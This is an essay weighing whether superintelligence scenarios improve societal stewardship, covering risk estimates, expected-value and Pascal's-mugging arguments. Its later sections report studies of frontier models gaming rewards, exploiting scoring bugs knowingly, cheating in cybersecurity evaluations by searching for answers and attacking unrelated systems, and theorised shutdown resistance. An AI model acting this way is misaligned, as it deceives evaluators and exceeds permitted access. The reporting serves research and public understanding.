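# Do Superintelligence Scenarios Make Societies Better Stewards of Their Future?

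## What do superintelligence scenarios ask, and what are they said to do for society?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in almost every domain, including science, planning, persuasion and the design of further machines. Nobody has built one, but philosophers and computer scientists have written for sixty years about what might follow if somebody did, and AI companies and governments have since joined them. Much of this writing is about machines, but some is about whether a society that thinks through such futures takes better care of its own future, or whether doing so impairs its judgment and distracts it from harm AI systems already cause.

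Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, suggested that a machine told to keep humans "safe and happy" might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book on the subject, uses the example to argue that a superintelligent machine would by default do what its makers asked, which may differ from what they wish they had asked.

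The coffins can appear in a thought experiment, a scenario or a forecast. A thought experiment uses an imagined case to isolate a principle. For example, it can test whether "keep people safe and happy" would be a good order for a machine that could carry out any order perfectly, even if nobody could build that machine. A scenario describes in detail how the future could go, without claiming that it will go that way. Here a firm might train a system to run a national health service and give it Armstrong's order. Managers come to rely on it, and by the time it starts to sedate healthy people, nobody has the access needed to switch it off. A forecast is a claim about how likely a future event is, or when it will happen, such as "a 5% chance by 2100".

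People who mistake a scenario for a forecast tend to criticise the wrong claim. Brundage complained that newspaper critics of Bostrom kept citing the limits of current AI, when Bostrom was arguing that making a superintelligent machine safe is hard enough to justify starting early, even if it is decades away. The distinction between scenarios and forecasts is not sharp, though. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that forecasts of advanced AI can work like scenarios in defence planning, where planners prepare for a contingency even if they disagree about its odds.

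An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) propose using the term mainly for extinction, as most discussion of AI does. Armstrong's example is an existential risk only in the broader sense, because the people in the coffins are alive.

### The philosophical questions

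Superintelligence scenarios raise the question of what goals a very powerful agent should have. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not by itself make the health-service machine kinder. His instrumental convergence thesis adds that very different final goals make the same intermediate goals useful, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources. Even a benevolent-sounding order to keep people safe gives a machine a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not carry out the order once it was off. Together, the two theses turn the old ethical question of what is good for people into a problem of how to word a machine's goals. An order to keep people "safe and happy", for example, omits freedom, truth and the company of others.

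Superintelligence scenarios also raise the question of who may choose a machine's goals. Bostrom's "common good principle" would allow the development of superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that superintelligence is near but presses the question harder, asking whose values a machine should be aligned with, and who decides, when people disagree profoundly about values. Klainerman considers it absurd to expect a machine to resolve those disagreements.

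Suppose the drafting succeeds, the machine understands the order as its makers meant it, and it runs the health service better than any ministry could. Should voters let it set priorities, and should they ever do so irrevocably? Better results count in favour. But self-government has value even when people make mistakes, and inspectors would find it difficult to check the judgment of a machine more capable than they are.

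The scenarios also concern future people because some of these outcomes cannot be undone. If the whole population were sedated, no later generation could choose anything. How much should that loss weigh against the needs of patients who are ill now? Klainerman cites an objection from Shyam Sankar, a critic of AI alarm, that speculative claims about the distant future serve to override the interests and freedoms of people alive today.

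### Three claims, and one against them

Defenders of such scenarios often run together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The attention claim is that an unlikely scenario can still warrant attention. It usually rests on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. By this measure, a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest one. Sarma and colleagues point out that governments plan thoroughly for a conflict over Taiwan or an attack like the one on September 11, 2001, even when they think such an event is unlikely.

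The learning claim is that a scenario can teach something even if it never happens. Brundage, for example, thought Bostrom's book held lessons for designing weaker AI systems. The claim concerns the scenario's content and doesn't depend on how likely the scenario is.

The stewardship claim is that discussing superintelligence scenarios leads societies to take better care of the long-run future. This is a causal claim, and only evidence about societies can support it. Someone can accept that a remote danger deserves attention and still suspect that public discussion of it causes panic, resignation or a race to build superintelligence first. Conversely, a badly reasoned scenario could still do good by frightening a parliament into founding a useful agency.

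According to the opposing claim, the distraction argument, talk of existential risk from AI draws attention and resources away from harms that AI systems already cause, such as misinformation, loss of privacy and biased decisions. Proponents often add that this talk benefits AI companies because their executives can use it to shift policy debate from current products to future machines.

### What would count as better stewardship

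The claim that superintelligence scenarios make societies better stewards of their future is too vague to test until we specify where the improvement should appear. It could appear at four levels: concern, deliberation, institutions and conduct.

Concern is how much people care or worry about the long-run future. Opinion polls measure it, but a single poll cannot identify its cause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, and that about eight in ten think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The same people also worried about jobs, which may explain some of their answers. Asking the same people before and after they encounter a scenario gives better evidence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*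 (2026) reports such a study from Harvard, but its audience was already concerned before the event began, with an average estimate of 50.5% for the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment.

Deliberation is reasoning together about what to do. Evidence of it would be hearings, citizens' assemblies or consultations in which a wider range of people take part, give reasons, answer objections and sometimes change their minds. A large audience is poor evidence of deliberation. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warned of extinction in September 2026, the thread drew more than 170 million views within days, by Klainerman's account, but the view count doesn't show whether anyone reasoned better afterwards.

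For institutions, the test is whether rules, public bodies and budgets last after news coverage fades. Evidence would be a law or an agency, together with a record (drafts, testimony, ministers' stated reasons) showing that it would not have existed, or would have been different, without the scenarios.

Conduct is what governments, companies and individuals do, especially when they have to give something up. For example, a firm might delay a profitable release, or a ministry might pay for safeguards against a danger that its successors will face. Promises and signatures do not count as conduct, however eminent the signatories.

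Progress at one level does not necessarily lead to progress at the next. At all four levels, the effect of the scenarios is also hard to separate from the effect of AI systems themselves, which improved a great deal in the years when the scenarios spread. A change in opinion or law may be a response to the systems, so anyone who credits the scenarios has to show what they added.

### From Good to the extinction statement

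Modern superintelligence scenarios begin with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that once people had built one machine far cleverer than themselves, they would never have to invent anything again, provided the machine stayed controllable. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one. Good called this an intelligence explosion. The writer Vernor Vinge took up the idea in a magazine essay in 1983 and a symposium paper in 1993, and compared the explosion to a singularity, the point in a black hole where understanding fails.

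Brundage recalls that for two more decades the subject appeared mostly in conference papers, edited volumes and journalists' books. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) systematically examined how a superintelligent machine might come about, why the default result could be catastrophe, and what might prevent it. The book argued against what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that nobody need take the future risks of AI seriously yet. Critics soon objected. The economist Robin Hanson replied that innovation is spread across the world, so no single project could improve intelligence in one place and leave everyone else behind. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that complexity might halt machines' progress, though by 2023 he was writing about AI systems that go rogue.

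In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Klainerman finds the company heads' signatures paradoxical, since few companies pursue the technology more aggressively.

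### How likely people now think it is

Most surveys cover artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches skilled people across intellectual work, rather than superintelligence. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys of AI researchers, conducted in 2023, which covered a more demanding milestone, machines that outperform humans at every task. Respondents in aggregate put a 10% chance on that by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The 50% date was thirteen years sooner than in a survey one year earlier. In spring 2026, a standing panel of experts gave general intelligence an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

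Some laboratory leaders expect it much sooner, in one to four years, Sarma and colleagues reported early in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, the step that would start Good's intelligence explosion.

The expert panel may underestimate the speed of AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median panelist gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One early success does not refute a 60% forecast, and skill at mathematics is not superintelligence, but it does weaken the case for relying on the panel's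 later dates.

Estimates of catastrophe vary far more, partly because people estimate the chances of different events. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, revisits the answers that 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey gave to a question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The expert panel considered a different event, in which AI causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate figures for slow and rapid progress in AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. Klainerman's notes and Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) give individual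 figures.

| Who | Event | By when | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Kauk |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Concerned experts | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 20% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
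| Sceptical forecasters | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | 0.12% | *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Catastrophic outcome | No date | 10–25% | Axios |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% | Klainerman |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Extinction | No date | About 50% | Klainerman |

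None of these numbers is based on past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who has put the risk at 10–20%, told CNN that such estimates are wild guesses. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that a figure like Hubinger's sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Kauk also asked 241 language models the researchers' question and got answers close to 10%, but the models are probably repeating published polls, so their agreement adds little evidence.

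Researchers also disagree about how worried to be. A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 people, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, writes that researchers are not. In November, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a newer survey of researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Both results can be right, since a person may want slower development for reasons unrelated to extinction.

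So people no longer agree that the probability is low. The concerned experts' estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics'. Different expectations about the pace of AI progress probably explain only part of that gap, since the expert panel's estimate is only five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. The rest must come from other disagreements, such as how a capable machine would behave and how well people would respond to early warnings.

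How someone can defend the scenarios depends on how likely they think the danger is. Someone who puts it at 20% this century will see the runaway health-service machine as a matter for ordinary contingency planning, and will object that calling it a distraction assumes the danger is remote, which is the point in dispute. That person needs no special argument about small probabilities and will judge the scenarios by whether they prepare people for the right danger. Someone who puts it at 0.12% does need such an argument, or must defend the scenarios for what they teach and for their effects on public life.

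## Does a low probability make a scenario not worth considering?

Nobody can study every unlikely danger, but probability alone is a poor guide to which ones to ignore. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely disregard it. Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, would like this principle to have a slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", because even well-qualified commentators forget it when they discuss AI. The essay replies to an editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk as fearmongering.

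Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Elastic seals called O-rings had failed in its booster rockets after a cold night. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had warned of such a catastrophe six months earlier, and on the eve of the launch they spent hours arguing for a delay. NASA officials were scornful, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

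According to Price, NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. Price's source is *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report, which gives 1 in 100,000 as the managers' estimate of the actual risk. Feynman remarks that at those odds NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. If the managers wanted 1 in 100,000 and knew the risk was 1 in 100, they were ignoring Price's principle, but if they sincerely believed their mistaken estimate, they might have followed it and launched anyway.

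*The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* traces that estimate to the Moon programme, when NASA found its own risk figures disturbingly high and stopped calculating them to avoid public concern. Even the engineers may have been too optimistic. Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, quotes a newspaper account of a later NASA study that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next sixteen, the last of which destroyed *Challenger*. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights and fell significantly only after accidents had exposed its causes. Safety could not be improved this way after human extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it.

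Price takes a stricter standard from commercial airlines, which have roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per ten million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the whole species. By that standard, even the sceptical forecasters' 0.12% is 12,000 times too high. The comparison is loose, because the airline figure covers one flight while the forecasters' figure covers the rest of the century, and because people accept the risk of flying in return for something they want. But 0.12% would still exceed a limit a thousand times laxer.

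### Who has to prove what

Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price also argues that it is reasonable to demand more proof from the side whose mistake would do much more harm. Emergency doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price concludes that people who want to set existential risk from AI aside need a far stronger case than people who want to examine it, and that their case must allow for the chance that they are wrong. A computer scientist who is 99% sure that superintelligence poses no danger still leaves a 1% chance that it does, which is 100,000 times Price's airline figure.

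Physicists have had a similar problem with particle colliders. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* describes how the US government authorised experiments at the Brookhaven laboratory partly because of a safety argument whose discussion of risk was seriously flawed. A later revision was adequate, but the laboratory apparently never sought new authorisation based on it. The collider harmed nobody, but if a safety argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious error, it cannot by itself justify billion-to-one confidence that an experiment is safe.

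It is less clear what proof worried people should have to offer. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt detailed claims about which materials would undergo fission and how an explosion would follow. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, thinks it reasonable to ask for the same about superintelligence, but gives reasons why nobody can easily supply it. If people can already describe a route to catastrophe, finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, and anyone who knew a workable route would be wise not to publish it. These reasons excuse the lack of detail, but they leave outsiders with little to check, just as they would have if the danger were imaginary.

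In such cases, Price advises listening to the experts, but concedes that there are major figures on both sides. Another difficulty, according to *Complex systems perspective in assessing risks in artificial intelligence*, is that risk assessors usually rank technical expertise above the experience of people whom AI systems have harmed. In any case, an unequal burden of proof determines only which side has to argue harder, not how much time or money a government should spend on the scenario.

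### When attention pays

A simple rule gives a first answer. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, r the share of that risk that attention would remove, L the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C the cost of the attention. Attention pays when

p × r × L > C

so the lowest probability at which it pays is C ÷ (r × L).

Suppose, for illustration, that a government can spend $1 billion on studying and preparing for a danger that would kill all 8 billion people alive, and that this would remove 1% of the risk. If each life is worth $1 million, L is $8 quadrillion, and the spending is worthwhile if p is above 1 in 80,000, about a hundredth of the sceptics' estimate. If the programme removes only one-millionth of the risk, p has to exceed 12.5%, which is higher than many worried people's estimates.

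A programme that passes this test is better than leaving the money unspent, but it may still be worse than another use of the money. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. At that price, $1 billion would save 200,000 lives. If r is 1%, the programme saves that many of 8 billion lives in expectation only if p is at least 0.25%. The sceptics' figure is below that threshold, and the concerned experts' 20% is far above it.

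| Share of the risk removed (r) | Lowest p at which $1 billion pays, at $1 million a life | Lowest p at which it also matches 200,000 lives saved elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00125% (1 in 80,000) | 0.25% |
| 0.01% | 0.125% | 25% |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 12.5% | None: even a certain catastrophe would not be enough |

Public argument is mostly about p, but making r a hundred times smaller has the same effect as making p a hundred times smaller. In the middle row, even the concerned experts should prefer bed nets. In the bottom row, the programme would save only 8,000 lives in expectation even if extinction were otherwise certain, so no value of p could justify choosing it over bed nets.

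An r of 1% for $1 billion may well be too high. Thorstad discusses a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that removing 1% of the existential risk from biological threats would cost $250 billion. If $1 billion bought a proportional share of that, r would be 0.004%, and p would have to reach 62.5% to match the bed nets. The figure may be different for AI, where $1 billion may achieve more because few people have worked on the problem. But GiveWell can draw on studies of how many children die with and without nets, and no such studies can show whether a research programme has prevented an extinction. r could even be negative, for instance if discussion of superintelligence leads a government to race to build it. In that case, a larger p or L would make the attention more harmful.

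The value of p is also uncertain. Price answers that risk managers always have to work with rough and contested probabilities, and that engineers had no large trials to rely on before *Challenger* either. But the engineers did have some relevant data. Feynman reports that a safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. No such record exists for human extinction. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord offered his well-known estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. That is precise enough when p is a thousand times above or below the threshold, but it is little help to someone choosing between bed nets and AI research when p is 0.12% and the threshold is 0.25%.

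### Counting future generations

The example counted only people now alive. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and counting them makes L far larger. Thorstad examines Bostrom's 2013 calculation that if a billion people live on Earth at any given time for another billion years, each for a century, there will be 10 quadrillion (10^16) future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. With 10^16 lives and r at 1%, the probability needed to match the bed nets falls from 0.25% to one in 500 million, so the rule would justify spending $1 billion on almost any extinction scenario.

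Thorstad objects that calculations of this kind treat a very large change as a small one. Because existential risk recurs, the chance of surviving N centuries with a risk of r_P in each is (1 − r_P)^N. A billion years is ten million centuries, so even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long requires a risk of less than about two in a million per century. Many of the people who worry most put this century's risk at 15–20%, so they would have to imagine it falling roughly 100,000-fold and staying there. People today may be able to lower the risk in their own century, but it is doubtful that they can lower it for millions of centuries.

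A related objection is that preventing one catastrophe does less good if humanity still faces other dangers, known as background risk. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, surviving this one brings, on average, only about four more. Thorstad applied this to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's figures. Using one of their estimates of how often biological catastrophes occur, prevention cost $18–50 per year of life saved. A background risk of 20% per century raised the cost to $7,100–20,000, and also assuming that the spending lowers risk only in the present century raised it to $35,000–100,000. GiveWell's figures imply about $100 per year of life for the best global health work. With a background risk of 1%, however, the result depended on how common biological catastrophes are. Using Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest set of estimates, biosecurity cost $13–50, still less than the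 best global health work.

Campaigners often cite high risk as a reason to act, but if the risk stays high in later centuries, there is less future to save. Thorstad's remaining criticism is that the calculations neglect population change. Under standard demographic models, there is a significant chance that the population will fall well below the one billion that Bostrom called conservative.

*There's a typo in the title of this post*, a comment on the paper, objects that Thorstad's "mistakes" are disputable assumptions about future risk and population, and that the moral arithmetic itself is sound. That seems fair, but it also means the assumptions can be rejected, most plausibly by holding that risk is high now but will soon fall to a permanently low level. Thorstad calls this view the Time of Perils Hypothesis. If it is right, surviving this century could secure an immense future. However,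 defenders of superintelligence scenarios don't need this hypothesis. The earlier example concerns the 8 billion people alive now and doesn't rely on a long future, so Thorstad's criticisms leave its thresholds almost unchanged.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), a reply by the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, mentions an estimate of 10^52 future people. If L is that large, dividing it by a few million makes no practical difference. But then the probability p hardly matters either, and following the rule starts to require actions that almost nobody would take.

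### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue based on an idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, shows how this can go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal refuses because he thinks larger promises are less likely to be kept. The mugger then claims to have magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep his word at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected value of the offer is 100 happy days, while the wallet is worth only one happy day to Pascal. He finds no error in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

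Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that buying him a pint will keep a vaccine laboratory open and so save humanity from a plague. The descendant puts the chance at one in a quadrillion. With 10^16 future lives at stake, buying the pint saves an expected ten lives, or a tenth of a life if humanity will almost certainly die out later anyway. The same reasoning complicates a choice between two grocery shops. Driving to one might cause a crash with a diplomat on the way to sign a peace treaty, while the other's bright orange packaging might put some future leader in an aggressive mood. Anyone can invent stories like these for every action, and at such tiny probabilities there is no way to tell which story outweighs the others, so even the sign of r in the rule is unknown.

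*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) argues that no cut-off works for deciding which probabilities are low enough to ignore. Suppose a new chemical gives each person a one in a million chance of dying. A village could reasonably ignore that risk, but the chemical would kill about 8,000 people if all 8 billion were exposed. Regulators would therefore have to apply the cut-off to the combined risk from everything the whole population will face over time, which nobody can predict. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) adds that what gets ignored depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Ten happy years can unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cut-off, and ignoring them all would mean ignoring the ten years.

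Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is general. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, then one for a hundred years at 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 trades you hold a ticket for an unimaginably long life, with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night. There are three ways to respond. On a reckless theory, you should make every trade, giving up a sure good for almost no chance of a vast one. On a timid theory, you should refuse some trade, which implies that no prize, however large, could compensate for a tiny loss of probability. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better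 than C, then A is better than C.

Some philosophers accept the reckless answer. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson compares spending $2,000 to prevent one malaria death for certain with spending it on research that has a minute chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson defends the research, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. The argument rests partly on how badly people judge small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. The alternatives also have strange consequences. If the world can contain only so much value, the value of ending poverty today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt or in a distant galaxy. Russell (2021) examined this kind of argument critically in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*,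 and Wilkinson has since defended it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

Whether superintelligence scenarios are worth considering doesn't depend on the outcome of this dispute. Price answers the mugging objection by arguing that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is about 12 trillion times the chance Pascal gave the mugger. People can take a chance of that size seriously without accepting a reckless theory, because timid theories need not ignore it.

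The reply addresses p, the probability of catastrophe, but not r, the share of that risk an action would remove. The rule depends on the product of the two, which can be extremely small for one person even when the danger is large. If someone thinks catastrophe has a 10% chance, and that a $20 donation would remove a trillionth of that risk, the donation has a one in ten trillion chance of preventing catastrophe. A government with $1 billion to spend can plausibly remove a much larger share. The mugging objection is therefore stronger against appeals to individuals to give up everything for the cause than against public bodies that spend modest sums on the problem.

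People may also disagree about what kind of improbability is involved. *Epistemic anxiety and epistemic risk* discusses two bombs imagined by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, each with a one in fourteen million chance of exploding. One goes off if certain numbers come up in the national lottery. The other goes off only if the weakest horse in a race wins by ten furlongs, a feeble football team beats Manchester United by ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish. Pritchard thinks the lottery bomb is riskier because it could easily explode. The two bombs are the same in expected value, but Pritchard's distinction may explain why two people who both call superintelligence unlikely can react so differently, if one imagines a long chain of absurd coincidences and the other imagines present trends continuing for a few more years.

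### Thinking about a scenario and acting on it

Lundgren and Stefánsson point out that "ignoring a risk" can mean either accepting it after thinking about it or never considering it at all. A patient may weigh a high risk of side effects and accept it because a medicine does enough good, whereas someone who applies a probability cut-off doesn't consider the risks below it. Price's principle is about what we may leave out of our deliberations. Someone can agree that we should deliberate about AI catastrophe and, after doing so, decide to do nothing.

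Thinking about a risk usually costs much less than acting on it, and it can be worthwhile even when it leads to no action. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a government is considering a $100 billion safeguard that would remove 10% of the risk. At $5,000 a life, the same money could save 20 million people, although no charity could really spend so much so well. The safeguard is then the better choice only if p is above 2.5%. Buying it loses about 19 million lives that the money could have saved if the sceptics are right, while refusing it loses 140 million if the concerned experts are right. A government that considers the two camps equally likely to be right should buy the safeguard, despite the even chance that the money would have saved far more lives elsewhere. A study that was certain to establish which camp was right would save 9.5 million lives in expectation, all of them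 by preventing an unnecessary purchase. If the study cost $10 million, or 2,000 lives at the same rate, it would be worth commissioning even with one chance in a thousand of settling the question.

The argument justifies paying for a study only if the study could change what somebody does, and some studies of superintelligence may leave both camps' views unchanged. Questions that have answers are more promising, and many of those are about r. In the earlier example of a machine that runs a national health service, a few weeks' work could establish who would still be able to switch it off after five years of relying on it. Running every hospital without the machine would be far more expensive, and patients it would have treated well would die. A person who puts the danger at 0.12% can reasonably support the study and still oppose giving up the machine.

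## What can a scenario teach if it never comes true?

Brundage's review of *Superintelligence* contains an early version of the learning claim. Brundage thought the book offered lessons about how to make weaker AI systems behave ethically and, perhaps more importantly, which methods to avoid. The book also provides a model for analysing the risks of a future technology. For example, Bostrom examined an "oracle", a machine that could only answer questions. Most of the approaches to AI safety that seem attractive at first turned out to be surprisingly dangerous. Engineers can use the same kind of analysis to look for hidden weaknesses in the safeguards on a power station or a payment system.

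Brundage added that designing and governing AI more democratically may be important whether or not superintelligence arrives, since AI already affected billions of people every day. This is a good reason for democratic governance, but it doesn't depend on the scenario. Someone who had never heard of superintelligence could reach the same conclusion from the number of people AI affects. A scenario teaches something only if it helps people notice or understand what they would otherwise have missed. It might isolate a mechanism that weaker systems share, make people state their values, or reveal assumptions they hold today.

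### A mechanism that weaker systems share

Brundage compares a superintelligence that follows its orders too literally to a genie in a bottle. Much simpler systems can fail in the same way, because people want one thing but specify or measure something slightly different, and the system pursues what they specified. If the makers of a hospital scheduling program score it on the length of the waiting list, it could do well by removing patients who haven't been treated.

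Researchers can measure this mistake by keeping two scores. In AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of toy tests that DeepMind researchers published in 2017, a program moves around a small grid and collects a reward it can observe. The experimenters also keep a hidden score for what they really wanted. If the visible reward is high and the hidden score is low, the program has exploited a badly specified goal. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a version for language models, in which leading models did this in several environments without any training on the task. The problem remained when the researchers trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. These models found a strategy that earned points and settled on it before they had ever tried the safe one.

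One of the grids tests resistance to shutdown, which Bostrom expected from machines with almost any goal. The program has to cross a square where the experimenters may stop it, but it can first press a button that prevents this. Language models got high hidden scores on this test, which would normally be a good sign, but the researchers found that the models had misunderstood the environment. A hospital that tested its own software this way could easily conclude that the software accepts being shut down when it has only misunderstood the test.

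Other studies found the same mechanism in the most capable models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) examines specification gaming, also known as reward hacking, in which a model takes actions that score well but the designers did not want. Every leading model did this in tests across eight environments, Grok 4 most often and Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning to improve the models' reasoning substantially raised the rate.

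*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's capability evaluations. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden "flag" while staying within set limits. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. CyberScoop reports that the cheating included searching the internet for solutions and attacking unrelated systems.

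Some cases of reward hacking are harmless. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how OpenAI trained a model with an automated grader that happened to prefer text mentioning goblins and similar creatures. The model learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on such text, and several models became fixated on them.

These measurements also correct the genie story, which suggests that the machine misunderstands its makers. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that models exploited bugs in scoring code while showing awareness that users did not want this. The orthogonality thesis allows for such behaviour, since a machine can understand what people want without having it as its goal.

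The story also suggests that people could solve the problem by wording the wish better, but a more explicit request did not help in one test that MIRI describes. Reward hacking occurred in 80% of runs under the original instructions and in 95% when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended.

Greater intelligence does not seem to be the cause either. In AISI's tests, more capable models were no more likely to cheat, and CyberScoop reports that the researchers blame training methods. Scenario writers also tend to give their machine one fixed goal, which does not describe current models well. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) covers 21 games with deliberate loopholes and reports that a model's rate of cheating in one setting did not predict its rate in another.

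### What people would want from the future

A scenario can also make people say what they value. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), an essay series from the research organisation Forethought, compares two ways to improve the long-run future. One is to make humanity more likely to avoid extinction and permanent disempowerment this century. The other, which MacAskill calls flourishing, is to make the future better if humanity avoids both.

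Let S be humanity's chance of surviving, and F the value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is then S × F. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for S and 10% for F, which gives 8% of the best feasible value. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Guaranteeing the best feasible future if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as guaranteeing survival.

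| Chance of surviving (S) | Value of the future after survival (F) | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from guaranteeing the best future after survival | Second gain ÷ first gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.44 |

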